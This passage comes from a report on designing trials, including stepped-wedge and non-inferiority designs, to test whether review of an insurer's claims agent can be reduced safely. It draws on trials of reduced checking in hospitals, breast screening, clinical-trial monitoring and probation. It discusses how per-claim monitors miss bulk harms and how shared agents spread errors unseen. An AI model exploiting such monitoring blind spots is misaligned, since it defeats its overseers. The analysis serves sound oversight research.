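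The calculation can limit how much a clean record under full review counts after that review is reduced. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the assessor is 90% confident that a car's new driving conditions are no worse than the old ones. A thousand clean trials in the old conditions then count as only about 120 in the new ones, and adding more old trials eventually makes almost no difference.

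An organisation could also build confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that a new aircraft type at first needs only enough evidence to cover six months of operation with a small fleet, and that those months then provide evidence for a larger one. The insurer could first reduce review for a small share of claims, provided it could restore full review before a fault spread.

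### Combining the two rates

To judge a cut, the insurer has to combine an estimate of the agent's failures with a measurement of what the oversight misses. Suppose it will accept an added catastrophe risk of 1 in 10,000 a month, the break-even figure in the earlier cost example, or about 0.0012 a year. If the agent issues a wrongful bulk order 0.1 times a year, the share that oversight misses may rise by

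0.0012 / 0.1 = 1.2 percentage points

If the lighter oversight caught all of 250 seeded bulk orders, the insurer could be 95% confident that its miss rate was at most 1.2%, and the cut in oversight would pass. But if the agent issued one such order a year, the test would allow the miss rate to rise by only 0.12 points, and the lighter oversight would have to catch about 2,500 seeded orders in a row to pass. If the insurer sets a 95% confidence limit on both the rate at which the agent issues these orders and the miss rate, the combined result has at least 90% confidence.

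The monitor that scores each claim separately would fail this test on the first seeded order. However, the insurer would run the test only if someone had already realized that bulk cancellations could lead to a catastrophe.

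## What does withdrawing oversight in random order add?

The trials described so far assign individual claims at random to full or lighter review. Some reductions in oversight are hard to assign claim by claim. If the insurer moves half of a team's reviewers to other work and changes the software for the rest, the change affects every claim the team handles. The insurer would probably make such a change in a few teams at a time, and if it chooses the order at random, the rollout also serves as an experiment.

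Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial. Clusters, such as teams or hospital wards, switch from one arrangement to another at staggered, randomly ordered times until all have switched. Researchers mostly use the design to introduce something new. In 2014 Terry Haines and colleagues proposed running it in reverse, so that every cluster starts with an existing service and later loses it. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* (Haines, Botti and colleagues, 2021) recommends the reverse form for routine services that nobody has shown to work. Few patients lose the service at first, and a monitoring committee can check the results each month and halt the withdrawal.

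The insurer's 12 teams, each handling 8,333 claims a month, could switch over five months:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams 1–3 | full | light | light | light | light |
| Teams 4–6 | full | full | light | light | light |
| Teams 7–9 | full | full | full | light | light |
| Teams 10–12 | full | full | full | full | light |

### Why the analysis must include the month

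In this grid, lighter review falls mostly in the later months, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of reducing review. Hemming, Taljaard and Grimshaw (2019) point out in *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* that few other randomised designs themselves create this kind of confounding.

Suppose the agent steadily improves, so that the harm rate under full review falls from 0.50% in month 1 to 0.30% in month 5, while the cut adds 0.1 percentage points, equal to the margin, wherever it applies. Averaged over the whole grid, the harm rate is 0.45% under both full and lighter review, so the cut looks harmless. Comparing teams within the same month shows the increase. In month 3, the rate is 0.50% for the six teams that have switched and 0.40% for the other six.

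The standard model makes this adjustment for all months at once. For team i in month j, the harm rate is

Yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + δXᵢⱼ + error

Here μ is the overall level, αᵢ is the lasting difference between team i and the average team, and βⱼ is the effect of month j on every team. Xᵢⱼ is 1 if team i has switched by month j and 0 otherwise, so δ is the effect of the cut. The model assumes that each month affects all teams equally and that the full effect of the cut appears at once and then stays constant.

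Month 5 adds less evidence than it seems to because no team still has full review, so a rise in harm could come from the cut in review or from something else that changed that month. Halkiewicz and Alexeev (2026) prove in *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* that data from such a month can only show differences between teams that switched at different times.

### How similarity within teams inflates the sample

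Claims handled by the same team tend to have similar outcomes, because the team has the same reviewers, habits and types of customer. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between teams. If a simple cluster trial has m claims per team, it needs more claims than a trial that randomises individual claims, by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

as *Statistical efficiency and optimal design for stepped cluster studies* sets out. With 8,333 claims per team and a correlation of only 0.0005, the factor is 1 + 8,332 × 0.0005, or about 5.2. The 62,500 claims per group that the insurer needed without clustering become about 323,000, or 39 teams in each group for a month.

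Even a correlation of 0.0005 means that the teams' underlying harm rates have a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points, which is larger than the margin. Running the trial for longer would measure each team's rate more precisely but would not reduce the differences between teams. If these differences last, a simple comparison needs at least 32 teams in each group, however many months it runs, and the insurer has 12 in total.

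A stepped wedge largely avoids this problem because it also compares each team with itself before and after the switch, so lasting differences between teams cancel out. Under the standard model, the insurer's five-month design has a standard error of 0.032 percentage points, and a harmless cut has about an 88% chance of passing with a margin of 0.1 percentage points. The chance would be 22% with six teams on each arrangement for the same five months and no earlier data. These figures are somewhat optimistic for so few teams, and the stepped wedge's advantage shrinks if the differences between teams change from month to month.

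### Removing weekend therapy from hospital wards

The first trials of the reverse design took place in Melbourne in 2014 and 2015. *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services* (Haines, Bowles and colleagues, 2017) reports on 12 medical and surgical wards in two hospitals. On weekends these wards had physiotherapists, occupational therapists, speech therapists, dietitians and social workers, but no randomised trial had shown that the service helped patients on such wards.

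In Trial 1, with 14,834 patients, each hospital withdrew the service from one ward a month in random order. In Trial 2, with 12,674 patients, the hospitals introduced a redesigned service to one ward after another. Hospital staff had helped design the new service, which had the same budget as the old one. People the researchers consulted during planning had predicted that clinicians at other hospitals would ignore a trial of the existing service alone, because they would consider that service badly designed and their own better.

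*Study protocol for two randomized controlled trials examining the effectiveness and safety* (Haines, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015) reports that the planners first considered a margin of 0.8 standard deviations. The length of patients' stays had a standard deviation of 7.5 days under the existing service, so this margin would have allowed an average of six extra days in hospital. Hospital managers rejected it as too wide. The final margins were one day for the average stay and two percentage points for three other outcomes.

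Trial 1 used the same margins as stopping rules. Researchers compared the results with the margins every month and sent blinded data to a monitoring committee at each hospital. Staff could also request a weekend therapist for a patient who met criteria agreed in advance. The hospitals approved only 28 such exceptions across both trials, 16 of them to check a patient's mobility after a fall.

The table gives the estimated effect of having no weekend service, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean worse results without it.

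| Outcome | Margin | Trial 1: no service vs existing service | Trial 2: no service vs redesigned service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed longer than expected | 2 points | +1 (−1 to +4) | −2 (−5 to −1) |
| Unplanned readmission within 28 days | 2 points | +1 (−1 to +3) | −1 (−2 to +1) |
| Any adverse event | 2 points | +1 (−1 to +3) | −3 (−5 to −0.4) |
| Average length of stay | 1 day | +1.3 (+0.9 to +1.8) | −1.6 (−2.0 to −1.1) |

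In Trial 1, every interval included its margin, so the researchers could not show that removing the existing service was non-inferior. In Trial 2, having no service was non-inferior on all four outcomes and significantly better on three.

### Why the two trials disagreed

Having no weekend service on the wards failed the non-inferiority test against the existing service in one trial but passed against the redesigned service in the other. Part of the reason may be that the existing service had been refined for years, while the researchers measured the redesigned one from its first day. An insurer could make the same mistake by rushing in a new review process and then finding that having no review is non-inferior to it. That result might reflect the state of the new process more than the value of review.

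Patients also stayed about a day longer during Trial 1's periods without a service than during Trial 2's, though this simple comparison could not adjust for the month. Trial 1's periods without a service fell largely in winter, when infections increase demand for medical admissions by about 20%. The model removes changes that affect all wards equally, but winter may fill a respiratory ward and have little effect on a surgical ward.

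Staff may also have needed time to adjust. When Haines and colleagues left out the first month after each withdrawal, the increase in the average stay fell from 1.3 days to 0.3 (interval 0.01 to 0.60), which passed the non-inferiority test. The other three outcomes remained inconclusive. The researchers added this analysis after peer reviewers suggested it, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. It also leaves out any harm during the transition. Patients who stay longer during a chaotic first month are still worse off, even if the long-term arrangement is acceptable. The insurer should decide before its trial whether to count the first month.

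Haines and colleagues concluded that hospitals could potentially put the money to better use. In the commentary *Decommissioning care*, Sheikh (2017) called the trials' answer clear. That claim is too strong for the service the hospitals already had, because Trial 1 was inconclusive on every main outcome.

Sheikh also thought that a promise to bring the service back could calm the public and staff. Haines, Skinner and colleagues (2014), in *Application of a novel disinvestment research design*, had planned to include three hospitals and 17 wards, but local opposition kept the third hospital out despite this promise. The promise also had a drawback, because the trials ended with the redesigned service in place on every remaining ward, and the hospitals would have to withdraw it again if they decided it was not worthwhile.

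### Cutting back a monitoring device

The next design was used to test mobilisation alarms, which resemble AI monitoring more closely. These alarms, usually pressure pads on a bed or chair, alert nurses when a patient at risk of falling gets up. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, a review, points out that an alarm helps only if someone responds in time. The same is true of an automated monitor that flags an AI agent's actions. In one observational study, 52% of alarms were false, and a nurse who was not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive.

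Haines and colleagues' 2021 design grouped 18 wards into nine pairs. Each month one pair left the current arrangement, and a second randomisation assigned one of its wards to "reduced" use of alarms and the other to "eliminated". The researchers could therefore compare all three arrangements over the same months, which was not possible in the Melbourne therapy trials.

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. A committee from the participating hospitals set the margin at 2 falls per 1,000 occupied bed-days by majority vote, after considering how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to justify their cost, the staff time and the disturbed sleep. The wards averaged about 10 falls per 1,000 bed-days under current use, so the margin allowed falls to rise by about a fifth.

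Reducing alarms raised falls by an estimated 0.22 per 1,000 bed-days, with an upper confidence limit of 2.00, just below the margin before rounding. Eliminating them raised falls by an estimated 0.90, with an upper limit of 3.68, so the trial did not show that elimination was non-inferior. Patients on wards without alarms reported less disturbed sleep.

Reduced use passed, but the result is fragile. Pu and colleagues used a one-sided 95% limit, so an arrangement exactly as bad as the margin would have a 5% chance of passing. Under the insurer's stricter 2.5% rule, the limit would be 2.34 and reduced use would fail. The researchers also changed their statistical model because the data did not fit the planned one. An earlier analysis in *Bed Alarms for the Prevention of Falls in Hospitals* (Haines, Pu and colleagues, 2024) found that neither arrangement was non-inferior.

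Adherence was also inconsistent. Wards assigned to reduced use met their target in 22 of 45 ward-months, and wards assigned to elimination did so in 29 of 45. Two wards had already dropped below the threshold for high use before they were scheduled to change. Alarm use fell substantially overall, but the wards differed less than planned, which makes it easier to pass a non-inferiority test.

### What a stopping rule can catch

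The alarm trial never triggered its stopping rule, but this is weak reassurance. The upper end of the 95% interval was above the margin when the trial finished, so the rule evidently required the whole interval to be above it. The interval for eliminated alarms still extended 3.3 falls on either side of the estimate at that point, so the rule would have stopped the trial only if the estimate had exceeded about 5.3, an increase of more than half.

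The insurer's trial would have the same weakness in its early months. After one month with three teams on lighter review, the standard error would be about 0.062 percentage points. The whole interval would lie above the margin only if the estimated increase exceeded 0.22 points, more than twice the margin. If the true increase were 0.15 points, the chance that this rule would stop the trial at that check would be roughly one in eight.

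A more protective rule would pause the next withdrawal when the estimate itself exceeds the margin, but it would also cause more false alarms. If the cut were harmless, the first check would pause the trial about 5% of the time, and later checks would add to that. A pause costs the insurer a few weeks of reviewers' wages, so it can accept more false alarms when deciding whether to pause than in the final decision.

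### Harm that grows after the cut

Reviewers who read fewer claims may gradually lose their skill, and dishonest customers may learn which claims nobody reads. In both cases the damage grows with exposure time, the time since a team switched. The standard model assumes the damage does not grow, and the error can be large enough to reverse the result.

Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, derived what the standard estimate measures when the effect changes. It is a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time, and some weights can be negative. For the insurer's grid, their formula gives

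0.97 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ − 0.09 × d₃ − 0.19 × d₄

where d₁ is the increase in harm in a team's first month after the cut, d₂ the increase in its second month, and so on. Suppose these increases are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Their average is 0.15, so the cut should fail. But the standard estimate is about −0.04, as if harm had fallen, and its interval would lie well below the margin.

This happens because teams that switched early serve as a comparison for teams that switch later. As the early teams get worse, part of their decline enters the model's estimate of how bad the month was for everyone, so the newly switched teams seem to be doing well.

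Kenny and colleagues' remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each exposure time and average them. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers can also estimate the effect at one chosen time, such as the fourth month after a cut. These estimates are less precise. For the insurer, averaging separate effects would multiply the variance by about 2.4 and reduce a harmless cut's chance of passing from 88% to 52%.

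The problem can arise in real trials. Halkiewicz and Alexeev calculated how much the effect can vary with exposure time before a 95% interval contains the true average less than 90% of the time. For the first Melbourne therapy trial, the limit was about 12% of the effect that a trial of that design would be planned to detect, and the estimated variation was about five times the limit.

Checking the data for variation may not help. Halkiewicz and Alexeev also examined a trial of digital support for tuberculosis patients and detected no variation, but the test had only a 37% chance of detecting variation large enough to halve the interval's coverage.

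They propose keeping some clusters on the old arrangement until the trial ends, so that every month has a comparison group. In simulations based on the Melbourne trial, doing this with two to five of the 12 wards reduced the variance of the more cautious analysis by 30–42%. If the insurer kept two of its 12 teams on full review throughout, its chance of passing a harmless cut would recover from 52% to about 66%.

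### Updates, shared staff and shared agents

An AI developer may update the agent during the trial. If every team receives the update on the same day, the month effects absorb the change in the agent's general error rate, but not the change in how many errors review prevents. If an update halves the agent's errors, review prevents about half as many, and the trial's estimate mixes the effect of reducing review of the old agent with the effect of reducing review of the new one.

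*Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, 2024) found that the standard estimate is fairly robust when effects change with calendar time. But an analysis designed for effects that change with exposure time can give an estimate with the wrong sign if the effect depends on calendar time, and an analysis designed for calendar time can do the same if the effect depends on exposure time. An insurer that expects both updates and fading skills therefore has no obviously safe choice of statistical model. It could avoid part of the problem by keeping one version of the agent for all five months, but it might then have to postpone improvements that prevent harm. Sending an update to some teams earlier than others would be worse, because the month effects could no longer account for it.

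Reviewers who move between teams can bias the result in either direction. If the insurer sends reviewers from switched teams to help those still on full review, full review may become better than it ever was, which makes the cut look worse than it is. If the newcomers bring a habit of skimming, full review gets worse and the cut looks harmless. The Melbourne researchers excluded patients who had been both on wards with the weekend service and on wards without it. The insurer could keep reviewers in their original teams during the trial, or move them to work outside claims.

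Delayed harm weakens the main safety advantage of a gradual withdrawal. If auditors need three months to establish whether a refusal was wrong, they will learn about the first claims under lighter review only after month 5, when all 12 teams have switched. The Melbourne protocol warned of a similar problem, that monthly checks could underestimate the average stay because the patients with the longest stays were still in hospital. The insurer could wait three months between steps, but the trial would then take 15 months plus the final wait, and the developer would be more likely to replace the agent. Either way, auditors should assign each harm to the month the agent decided the claim, and follow every claim for the same length of time.

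The most serious problem is harm that spreads between teams. Suppose all the teams share one agent, which learns from reviewers' corrections. As teams switch to reduced review, the agent receives fewer corrections and makes more mistakes everywhere, including in teams still on full review. The month effects therefore absorb this damage, and the estimated effect of the cut leaves it out. A fault that corrupts shared customer records would have the same result. No randomisation within the company can measure such harm. The insurer would need to compare the shared agent with a separate copy that still receives all its corrections, or compare itself with another company.

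### Claims, teams or steps?

The table compares designs that each use the insurer's 12 teams for five months, or 500,000 claims. It assumes that the cut is harmless and the margin is 0.1 percentage points.

| Design | Standard error (points) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Individual claims randomised | 0.018 | over 99% |
| Six teams switch in month 1, six never | 0.083 | 22% |
| Six teams switch in month 2, six never | 0.041 | 68% |
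| Stepped wedge, constant effect assumed | 0.032 | 88% |
| Stepped wedge, effect may change over time | 0.050 | 52% |
| The same, with two teams never switched | 0.042 | 66% |

Randomising individual claims is by far the most efficient design. At $50 an audit, the earlier trial of 125,000 claims would cost $6.25 million, whereas auditing all 500,000 claims in a stepped wedge would cost $25 million, more than five years of the savings from the cut. If the insurer only wants people to stop reading certain claims, it should randomise the claims. But such a trial could miss effects on the reviewers themselves, who stay in practice while they still handle plenty of fully reviewed claims and may lose that practice once the cut applies to everything.

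When the insurer has to switch whole teams, the choice between a parallel trial and a stepped wedge depends mainly on whether harm could grow after the cut. One month of earlier data makes the parallel trial far more precise, because it can then compare each team with itself, as a stepped wedge does. The parallel trial's estimate is also a plain average over the months since the cut, with no negative weights. A stepped wedge does better only if the effect is constant, which is hard to know in advance for a change to people's habits.

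A stepped wedge still makes sense when the insurer can retrain only a few teams at a time. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* supports the design when a rollout will be phased anyway, because the design provides better evidence than most evaluations without randomisation. However, it commits the insurer to switching every team before the final analysis. If the cut then fails, the insurer needs enough trained reviewers to restore full review in all 12 teams.

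## What have trials of reduced checking found?

Researchers have run large randomised trials of lighter checking in breast screening, clinical trial monitoring and probation. None found significantly more harm under lighter checking, but the results support different conclusions because the screening trial also gave radiologists a new tool, the monitoring trial may have compared two arrangements that both prevented little harm, and the probation trial had no non-inferiority margin.

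### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

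The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Doctors diagnose these cancers outside the screening visit, so a radiologist can't keep one out of the count by overlooking it. The margin was a 20% increase, or about one more interval cancer per 2,800 women at the control group's rate.

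The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the detection rates.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers detected at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
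| Share of all these cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The ratio of the interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end was below the non-inferiority limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed the test. It also reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, which implies roughly 88% of scans had a single reader.

### Why MASAI passed

The rates and group sizes imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.15, which reproduces the published confidence interval. With a standard error that large, the trial could show non-inferiority only if the estimated ratio was about 0.89 or lower. By the same formula, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit above 1.20.

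If the two arrangements had truly been equal, a trial with 175 interval cancers would have passed only about 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, it would have needed about 945 interval cancers, and therefore about 570,000 women. At its actual size, the trial had an 80% chance of passing only if AI-supported screening truly reduced interval cancers by about 21%.

The pass is still valid, because an arrangement that truly raised interval cancers by 20% would have had only about a 2.5% chance of passing. But the trial passed because the AI group did better than the control group, and luck may explain part of that difference. If an organisation thinks its lighter arrangement will only match the old one, it should expect a trial of this size to be inconclusive.

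Screening with AI also detected more cancers, which is some reason to think that the improvement was real. However, the percentages in the table imply that screening detected about 76 more cancers in the AI group, while that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The estimate of 11 is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with anything from 37 fewer to 15 more. The additional detections with no matching fall in interval cancers may include cancers that the next screening round would have found anyway, and some that would never have made the woman ill. The expert panel thinks the benefit is genuine because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

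The main difficulty in applying MASAI to decisions about oversight is that it both removed the second reader from most scans and gave the remaining reader help from AI. An insurer that removed reviewers without giving the others new help would be making only the first change, and MASAI does not estimate the effect of that change alone.

The researchers checked for harm before they had data on interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. A sharp fall in detection would have been a sign of harm long before the missed cancers surfaced. The insurer could likewise use the number of errors its reviewers catch as an early warning, and base the final decision on the audited harm rate.

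### Could AI read alone?

MASAI kept at least one radiologist on every scan, whereas the insurer's proposal leaves 80% of claims with no human reader. ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, examined something closer to the insurer's proposal. Radiologists and AI read the same women's scans in this study, which is reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023). This paired design needs fewer women than a randomised one because differences between women cancel out.

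In a study of 55,581 women, one radiologist with AI was non-inferior to two radiologists (Physician's Weekly, 2023). The researchers also compared AI alone with two radiologists (AuntMinnie, *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*). They had used outside data to fix the score at which the AI flagged a scan, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, so they could not choose a threshold that made the AI look more accurate.

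Dembrower and colleagues used a weaker outcome measure than MASAI's. They counted cancers found through screening within three months of the mammogram, so the count excluded any cancer that both the radiologists and the AI missed. Because radiologists also read the scans, no woman's result depended on AI alone. A paired study also can't show how radiologists' work would change if AI replaced some of them.

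The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) followed women for longer (39 months), so the researchers could include cancers that the original readers had missed. It tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms. The AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and it flagged a quarter of the interval cancers.

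Among women without cancer, the AI raised a false alarm for 5.7% and the first reader for 4.8%. The AI passed the non-inferiority test on this measure too, but the margin was 5 percentage points, which would have let false alarms roughly double. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they found that the data had shifted and had to recalibrate the system's threshold. A screening service that had already cut readers based on the results from past mammograms would have had fewer people to notice the mistakes.

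*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes another British study, GEMINI, in which two people still read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a scan that the AI had flagged, senior readers reviewed it. This design measures how many extra cancers the AI finds when added to full human review during live screening, but it can't measure how many cancers a screening service would miss if it removed a reader.

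Results are also specific to the version of the software tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on one set of mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would therefore send more of these cancers to two readers. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of the cancers that screening had not originally detected would have had one reader instead of two.

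### Half as much monitoring of clinical trials

Monitors oversee clinical trials by visiting the hospitals and clinics that recruit patients, checking consent forms and comparing the trial's data with medical records. *OPTIMON* (Chêne and Journot, 2006) puts the cost of this monitoring at 20–40% of research spending.

The German ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), randomised 213 sites in 11 clinical trials to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors checked every patient's data against the medical records. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they checked key data for a sample of patients and returned more often to sites with noticeable problems. Extensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site.

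Auditors not involved in the monitoring then examined the files of 1,618 patients, spending an average of 2.6 hours on each. They did not know which kind of monitoring each site had received. The main outcome was the share of patients with at least one major violation of the rules on consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of results or reporting of serious adverse events. Violations that the monitors had already corrected did not count.

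Without these audits, the study's results would have been badly misleading. The monitors reported problems for 61.6% of patients under extensive monitoring but only 33.3% under risk-adapted monitoring, because they checked fewer patients in the risk-adapted group. The auditors found major violations for 64.2% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59.2% under risk-adapted monitoring.

Brosteanu and colleagues set a margin of 0.60 on the log-odds scale. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of patients with a violation. The margin therefore allows the odds to rise by a factor of e^0.60, or 1.82. The planners expected this to allow a rise from 7% of patients to 12%. But the auditors found violations in 64.2% of patients, and from that rate the same margin allows a rise to about 77%, or 12 more patients in every hundred instead of five.

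The estimated effect of risk-adapted monitoring was −0.04 (95% interval −0.40 to 0.33), so it passed the non-inferiority test. Brosteanu and colleagues calculate that extensive monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with violations by at most 8.2 percentage points, and by less if violations were rare.

### Did either kind of monitoring work?

The planners had expected auditors to find major violations in 5–10% of patients, but the share ranged from 18% to 99%, depending on the trial. The study may show that light monitoring is enough, or that neither kind of monitoring prevented many violations.

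Among patients whose files they checked fully, monitors found problems in 62.0% under extensive monitoring and 64.1% under the lighter, risk-adapted monitoring. Checking a sample of files was therefore enough to show how common violations were. It can't correct errors in the unchecked files, but it can alert the people running a trial to a problem, which helps if they act on the warning.

Brosteanu and colleagues describe the response to monitors' findings in some of the trials as "unassertive." If staff had learned from the monitors' visits, violations would have declined among patients who joined a site later, but the researchers found no consistent decline. ADAMON had no group without monitoring, and its researchers knew of no earlier fully published trial that compared monitoring strategies. They therefore had no M1, the measured benefit of the existing safeguard, from which to derive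 a margin.

The main outcome was also coarse, which weakens the study's assay sensitivity. It counted a patient with one violation the same as a patient with five. In one of the trials, all but one of the 68 audited patients had a major violation, so even a large difference between the two kinds of monitoring would barely have changed the result. Monitors in both groups checked consent forms for all patients, so a similar rate of consent violations gives little information about the effect of checking fewer forms.

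The outcome also treated a late report of a serious adverse event the same as a missing one. Among the events that sites reported late or not at all, 50 of 162 (31%) were never reported under risk-adapted monitoring, compared with 23 of 128 (18%) under extensive monitoring. This comparison was exploratory, and the mix of trials differed between the groups. But an unreported event can hide a danger to other patients, so it may matter more than many of the consent violations, which were only missing or late dates beside a signature.

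Monitoring did correct some mistakes. Auditors no longer found 298 of the 432 consent problems that monitors had found. ADAMON is best read as showing that, given how these trials used their monitors, the second half of the monitoring effort achieved little that auditors could detect. Violation rates were still far higher than anyone had planned for. Brosteanu and colleagues blame unnecessarily complicated trial rules for many of the violations, and state that they have not shown that on-site monitoring can safely be omitted.

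### Later evidence on monitoring

OPTIMON, a French counterpart to ADAMON, also compared a classical monitoring strategy with a lighter one based on risk. Its investigators planned a randomised non-inferiority trial with 1,800 patients, according to Veeva's *Optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies*, and excluded studies at the highest risk level. *Validation of a risk-assessment scale and a risk-adapted monitoring plan* describes how they first tested their risk scale by having 49 assessors apply it to 200 study protocols.

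Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 systematic review, pooled two large studies that compared risk-based with extensive monitoring. The ratio of major or critical findings was 1.03 (95% interval 0.81 to 1.33). Cochrane concluded with moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring is not inferior. But the interval's upper limit is a third more findings, so the pooled result would fail a test with MASAI's margin of 20%.

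The review also includes a trial that removed visits altogether at some sites. All sites had central statistical monitoring and checks by local staff, and the rest also had annual visits from monitors. Monitoring found major or critical problems for 6.4% of participants with the visits and 3.8% without them. Since visits uncover problems that would otherwise go unrecorded, the lower figure probably reflects missed problems rather than better conduct. According to Cochrane, none of the missed findings seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results, and the visits cost about $2 million. This is a better argument for dropping the visits than the lower count of problems, because it takes into account the consequences of what was missed.

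Risk-based monitoring also depends on knowing where the risk is. The University Hospital in Basel adopted ADAMON's approach in 2012, and von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues (2017), in *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, examined 43 studies that its monitors had visited. High-risk studies tended to have fewer findings than the others. The categories may still have been right, because 95% of the findings concerned administration or patients' rights and only 1% concerned patients' safety, so a study could be dangerous and still have few findings. But von Niederhäusern and colleagues concluded that the scheme gave too little weight to the factors that best predicted findings, and the monitors feared that infrequent visits would miss systematic errors.

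### Fewer meetings with probation officers

Unlike mammograms, people on probation know that someone is supervising them and can change their behaviour. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime programmes, deterrence theory predicts more crime under lighter supervision. Other theories predict less crime, because supervision can provoke defiance and bring low-risk people into contact with others who encourage them to offend.

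In 2007 Philadelphia's probation department began a randomised trial with 1,559 people. It chose them with a forecasting model made up of many decision trees, each trained on past cases. People were eligible only if more than half of the trees predicted that they would not be charged with a serious crime within two years. The department assigned 800 people to two officers with about 400 cases each and left 759 under standard supervision. The 800 were due to visit the office every six months and to telephone between visits.

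Contact with officers fell by about 45% for people on the large caseloads, according to CrimeSolutions. The department's own report, *The APPD Randomized Controlled Trial in Low Risk Supervision* (Ahlman and Kurtz, 2008), counted visits only until a person's first new arrest. It found an average of one visit every three months on the large caseloads, compared with 2.4 under standard supervision.

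Over the year, police arrested 123 people on the large caseloads (15.4%) and 110 under standard supervision (14.5%). The difference was not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −2.7 to +4.4 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from 18% fewer arrests to 30% more. The results therefore don't support Ahlman and Kurtz's claim that they "clearly indicate that large caseloads do not increase the risk of arrest".

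The department had not set a margin. The large caseloads would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of five percentage points but failed one with a margin of 20%, or 2.9 points. The trial would have needed about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing with the 20% margin, assuming no true difference.

The department's main concern was serious crime, about which the trial provided even less information. Police arrested 8 people on the large caseloads and 13 under standard supervision for serious offences. The ratio of the two rates is 0.58, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.24 to 1.41. The estimate favours lighter supervision, but the interval doesn't rule out a substantial increase in serious arrests.

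Some features of the trial would also have made the groups look more alike. About 18% of the people assigned to large caseloads did not receive the lighter supervision, but the researchers rightly analysed them as part of that group. If the whole effect fell on the other 82%, the upper limit for them would be about 5.4 points instead of 4.4. The court records left out offences outside the city.

The department told people on the large caseloads that a new arrest would return them to standard supervision. The trial therefore tested lighter supervision together with the threat of losing it. Returning people to standard supervision could not have affected whether they were arrested a first time, but it may have limited later offences. A department that reduced supervision permanently might get a different result.

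Ahlman and Kurtz also treated a fall in warrants for absconding, from 11.7% to 7.6%, as a benefit. But people on the large caseloads had fewer appointments to miss, and officers issued a warrant only after six months without contact, so the fall may reflect the new rules more than better behaviour. In Hyatt and Barnes's study of more than 800 high-risk probationers, those under closer supervision were just as likely to reoffend but had higher rates of absconding, probation violations and incarceration.

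Their finding also weakens part of the case for the Philadelphia cut. The department wanted to move officers from low-risk to high-risk people. If closer supervision of high-risk people does not reduce crime, the cut may save effort without making anyone safer. The finding also raises the possibility that standard supervision of low-risk people prevents little crime, in which case halving it could do little damage.

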